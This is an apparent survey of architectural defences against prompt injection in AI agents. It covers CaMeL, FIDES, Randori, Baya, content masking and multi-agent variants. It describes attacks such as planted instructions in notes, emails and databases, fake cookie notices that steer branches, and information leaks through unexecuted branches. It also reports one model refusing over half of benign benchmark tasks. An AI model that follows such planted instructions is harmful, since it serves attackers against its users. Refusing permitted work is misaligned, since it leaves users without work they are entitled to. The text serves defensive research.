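Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue from the designs themselves and from ten case studies. They took no measurements, so they have no figures for how many tasks such agents complete or how much the agents cost. Other researchers have since tested related designs on websites, which are a hard case because a single page may mix a shop's own buttons with strangers' reviews.

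*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the parts of a page that strangers could have written. The agent sees a placeholder such as "user comment" and can ask a quarantined LLM about the hidden text, but the LLM must answer with a number, a date, a true-or-false value or a choice from a list. On ten websites built for the test, which contained no attacks, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, the researchers planted attacks in the pages, and none succeeded. On GitLab, a site for sharing code, the agents could not answer questions such as what feature someone was requesting, because the answer is free text. When the researchers let the quarantined LLM return text that the agent's user had approved, the agents could complete those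 tasks again.

The data flow remained open, so an agent that has to pick one item from several may pick the wrong one if an attacker's item deceives the quarantined LLM. The guarantee also depends on every untrusted region being marked correctly. When Nikolić and colleagues had a model do the marking, it missed some regions on GitLab and Booking.com, and the agent would have read any attack placed in them.

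A fixed program may, in principle, suit most web tasks. Piet and colleagues reviewed the 860 tasks of WebArena, a standard test for web agents, and judged that a programmer could write a program for every one without seeing the site's content. For 81% of the tasks, the program could run without a language model. But they assumed that each website offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions for programs to call, and few do. The functions built into WebArena's forum site are enough for only 33% of its tasks.

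*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, an agent that uses the missing functions, which the researchers wrote by hand for four sites. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An ordinary agent that chose each step after seeing the last result completed 66.7% with the same functions and 55.1% with only a browser. Baya improved security and also completed more tasks, perhaps because writing one program from well-described functions is easier than choosing dozens of clicks. However, it took about five and a half minutes and cost $0.70 per task, while the ordinary agent with the same functions took under a minute and a half and cost $0.34.

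In the security test, no attack changed Baya's actions, while attacks influenced the ordinary agents in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases. Very few of those attacks reached their final goal, and the highest rate for any model on any site was 5.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ordinary agent that had the same functions as Baya also resisted every attack, and on the forum site it completed 91.7% of users' tasks, compared with Baya's 61.1%. For that model and those attacks, the fixed program made the agent less useful without measurably improving safety. Its advantage is that its protection does not depend on the model resisting the next attack. The protection is limited, though, because Chow and colleagues do not try to stop an attacker from influencing the result of a task, for example by getting the agent to buy a counterfeit.

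Baya also shows how easily untrusted text can get back to the planner. When a program fails, the planner receives the error message and may rewrite the program up to three times. Chow and colleagues have to assume that these messages never repeat text from the site, since an attacker could otherwise use an error message to send text to the planner.

Some tasks do not fit a fixed program. Baya cannot carry out a request to find the boss's email and do whatever it says, because the instructions are in the email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent must revise its plan as it works on complex, changing tasks, and acknowledges that untrusted data can then influence the plan again.

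Google accepted that risk in its Chrome browser, where the planning model reads web pages (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). A second model, partly inspired by the dual-LLM pattern, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. This checker sees only a description of the action and none of the page's unfiltered text, so an attacker cannot address it directly. But the checker can still misjudge an action, and the planner may already be following an attacker's instructions. If those instructions lead to something that looks like what the user wanted, such as the right shirt from a dishonest seller, the checker may well approve it. Chrome is designed to ask the user before completing a purchase, but the user would then have to notice that the seller is dishonest.

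## CaMeL: tracking where each piece of data came from

Suppose a user asks a dual-LLM assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. The privileged LLM can plan this without reading the notes. But the quarantined LLM has to extract the address from them, and an attacker who has added a line to the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly but sends the document to the attacker.

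Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning") proposes a fix that keeps the two models and adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first mitigation he had seen that was claimed to provide strong guarantees.

### From a request to a checked program

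The privileged LLM turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and attaches a capability tag to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tag records the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short Python function that examines the call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or denies the call.

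Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. One policy always allows the program to fetch the email. Another allows it to send an email only to a trusted recipient. The program has three steps:

1. `email = get_last_email()` fetches the message. A stranger could have written it, so the interpreter treats `email` as untrusted.
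2. `address = query_quarantined_llm(...)` asks the quarantined LLM for Bob's address and accepts only something in the format of an email address. This keeps out a paragraph of instructions, but an attacker's address has the right format too. The interpreter computed `address` from `email`, so it treats `address` as untrusted as well.
3. `send_email(...)` uses a subject and body that the privileged LLM wrote itself, with `address` as the recipient. The policy checks the recipient before anything leaves. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the email goes out. If not, CaMeL can ask the user to approve it.

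Bob's real address would carry the same tag as a false one, so CaMeL would also interrupt a harmless reminder to a new contact. The protection doesn't depend on a model noticing the attack, but it produces more approval requests, which people tend to accept without reading.

Policies can also use the list of permitted readers. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that blocks an email containing private data if the recipient is not allowed to read that data. In the case of Bob's document, such a policy could block the theft even if no one recognized the address as false.

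The design may also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined LLM can be a small model that runs on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged LLM then never has to see the emails.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, which the DeepMind paper acknowledges is a burden. Willison, after two decades in application security, is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires end users to think about security policies, and hopes for well-chosen defaults. Another problem is that CaMeL applies a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so an agent may do a lot of work before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program against some rules before it runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer from a company's network without the required approval, their software finds the missing step and prompts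 the privileged LLM to repair the plan.

### What the policies add and what they cost

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attack goals in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel service. The attacks are in the data the agent's tools return. DeepMind's researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. They ran each of 16 tasks three times without an attack, then three times with each of nine attacks. The table leaves out the attacked runs that did not finish.

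| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many tasks. The policies forbid the agent from acting on something it has read in a file, such as the account number on a bill, but many banking tasks require this. That is a large loss of usefulness to stop attacks that succeeded less than 1% of the time without the policies.

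But the benchmark probably understates how much the policies help. Garby and colleagues divided the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97, the attack needs a tool call that the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker cannot get an agent to transfer money if its plan only summarizes recent transactions. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks, with or without policies. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls the attacker needs, so the attack could succeed by changing a value. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in only 3 of the 282 runs in this group, which suggests that the quarantined LLM usually returned the right value despite the attack. An attacker who focused on making a false account number look genuine might do better.

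The remaining two successful attacks were in the group of 97, where planning first should have been enough. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged LLM had not seen the attack, but it wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said.

### Leaks through branches that do not run

A guarantee based on tags is only as good as the interpreter that tracks them, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's. Suppose a program emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance is above some threshold. Receiving the email would tell the outsider that the balance is high. CaMeL blocks this, because the decision to send depends on a private value. It misses a more roundabout version, which works like this:

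```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: low = False
if low: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

When the balance is high, the third line changes `low`, and CaMeL marks `low` as private. The fourth line then does nothing, so CaMeL never marks `rich` as private, even though `rich` is still true only because the balance is high. The last line appears to depend on nothing private, so the email goes out. CaMeL updates tags only on the branch that runs, but here the information comes from a branch that did not run. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974.

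CaMeL's retry loop can leak more data. When a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter lets the privileged LLM try again. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

Both leaks are gaps in CaMeL's guarantee, but an attacker would struggle to use them. The privileged LLM writes the program before CaMeL reads anything untrusted, and there is no reason for that program to contain code like this. Garby and colleagues found a flaw that looks more serious to me. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, which ordinary programs do all the time, CaMeL treats the value as trusted.

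They built an alternative, a small programming language called LLMbda, in which every operation passes the labels of the values it uses on to its result. They proved that secret or untrusted inputs cannot influence a result labelled public and trusted, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof checker Lean verified the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. The developer still has to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

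Their agent, Randori, tests its program in a simulated world until it works and only then runs it on real data, which avoids CaMeL's leaky retries. The privileged LLM may also "endorse" a particular untrusted value, deciding in advance that the program can treat it as trusted. Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and 31 with MiMo-v2.5, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. Without endorsement, it completed 30 tasks with Qwen and 26 with MiMo.

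Randori therefore far exceeded CaMeL's 18 tasks with almost no loss of security, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and part of its gain comes from endorsement, a deliberate exception to the tracking. The proof guarantees that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets by mislabelling them as public, but a careless planner can still endorse an attacker's account number.

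### Planning one step at a time

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data and checks policies before tool calls, but its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES hides a tool's result from the planner only if reading it would restrict what the planner may do next (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). A quarantined LLM can extract limited information from the hidden results.

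With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner under policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. But its protection of secrets is weaker in one respect, because by design it does not track how a secret influences which action the agent takes. It would not catch even the simple version of the bank-balance leak.

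### Agents that operate a screen

Each tool in AgentDojo has a clear function, such as sending an email or reading a calendar. Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the plan must allow for pop-ups, failed clicks and unfamiliar pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines of code, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo, compared with 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches for screen tasks. Roughly half of each screen-task plan consisted of alternatives that did not run.

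The researchers used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. In the CaMeL version of each agent, a separate privileged LLM did the planning and the original model only interpreted the screen. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without a defence, its CaMeL version completed 31 (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five attempts. Of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, had completed without a defence, its CaMeL version completed 25 (42%) on the first attempt and 39 (65%) within five.

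The five-attempt figures count a task as completed if any attempt worked. A real user would need a way to pick the successful attempt, and could not take back an email that a failed one had sent. The paper also reports a 19% improvement for small models, but this counts three attempts for the CaMeL version and includes 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as successes by default. UI-TARS completed 60 of the other 339 tasks without CaMeL, and the CaMeL version completed 51 on its first attempt.

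GPT-5 did best of the nine planners tested, completing 12 of 17 tasks, followed by Grok-4 with 10. The others were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120b. Success depended mainly on the planner, and all the models in this test are now old, so a current model would probably do better.

A stronger planner would not solve the remaining security problem. Foerster and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, because a policy cannot tell whether a click at certain coordinates will log the user in or delete a file. An attacker can therefore still send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan, which is called branch steering. For example, plans for web tasks usually include a step for closing cookie notices. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's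 site. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but versions of the attack got past both.

They also built a FIDES version, which completed about as many tasks within five attempts. The FIDES version sent the planner the full history at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

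### Several agents, newer models and speed

Companies increasingly use systems in which one agent gives instructions to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee no longer holds in such systems, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent treated the text as untrusted and never showed it to its own planner. But it included the summary in its request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

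The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the tags on the data. The test used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. It covered 949 combinations of task and attack for each model, without security policies.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
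|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Its completion rates exclude those refusals. With CaMeL in each agent, attacks still succeeded 0.5% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none succeeded against multi-CaMeL.

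The models that most needed CaMeL's protection also lost the most ability to complete tasks when using it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the easiest to attack, and both lost more than a third of the benchmark's tasks even without multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 lost far fewer, but it had resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is safe without CaMeL, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition succeeded against every leading model tested there.

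CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) reports that CaMeL took an average of 81.7 seconds per case on 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, compared with 6.3 seconds for an undefended agent and 10.3 seconds for the paper's own system, ToolFence. That system lets the agent plan as it goes, checks each tool call against permissions derived from the user's request, and asks an isolated model about calls that those permissions don't cover. On AgentDojo as a whole, both systems stopped every attack, but CaMeL completed 43.1% of tasks and ToolFence 64.3%, compared with 66.3% with no defence.

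Li and colleagues have an interest in a favourable comparison, but their results show that some attacks get past CaMeL. Attackers succeeded 12.3% of the time when they hid instructions in tool descriptions, which CaMeL's planner reads and trusts. Attacks spread over many steps succeeded 35.2% of the time against CaMeL and 29.4% against ToolFence.

AgentDojo may also make CaMeL look more useful than it is. *AgentDyn* (2026) notes that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, and introduces a benchmark with more such tasks. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL completed none of the new benchmark's tasks with any model tested in *AgentDyn*. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completes nothing. Fixed plans may not be the only cause of the failure, since *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL would need extensive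 policies written for each group of tasks.

### When the user tells the agent to obey a file

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The privileged LLM had endorsed the file's contents in advance, as the task required. DeepMind's researchers had seen the same attack succeed against CaMeL and classed it as outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

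Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but also cannot pay a genuine bill from a file. Foerster and colleagues describe the same limit in CaMeL and FIDES, whose planners cannot decide what to do when the necessary steps are in text they may not read. Garby and colleagues compared the attacks that still succeeded in tests of four systems, including CaMeL, FIDES and Randori, and concluded that they reflect a limit of tracking where data came from. Some are harmless, such as when an agent quotes a hotel review containing the attacker's words and so counts as hijacked, but the payment attack is harmful. A tag can correctly record that the account number came from the file, but that is where the user told the agent to get it. A user who tells an agent to do what a file says has authorized whatever the file contains, and a system could distinguish the attacker's bill from the real one only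 by judging their contents.
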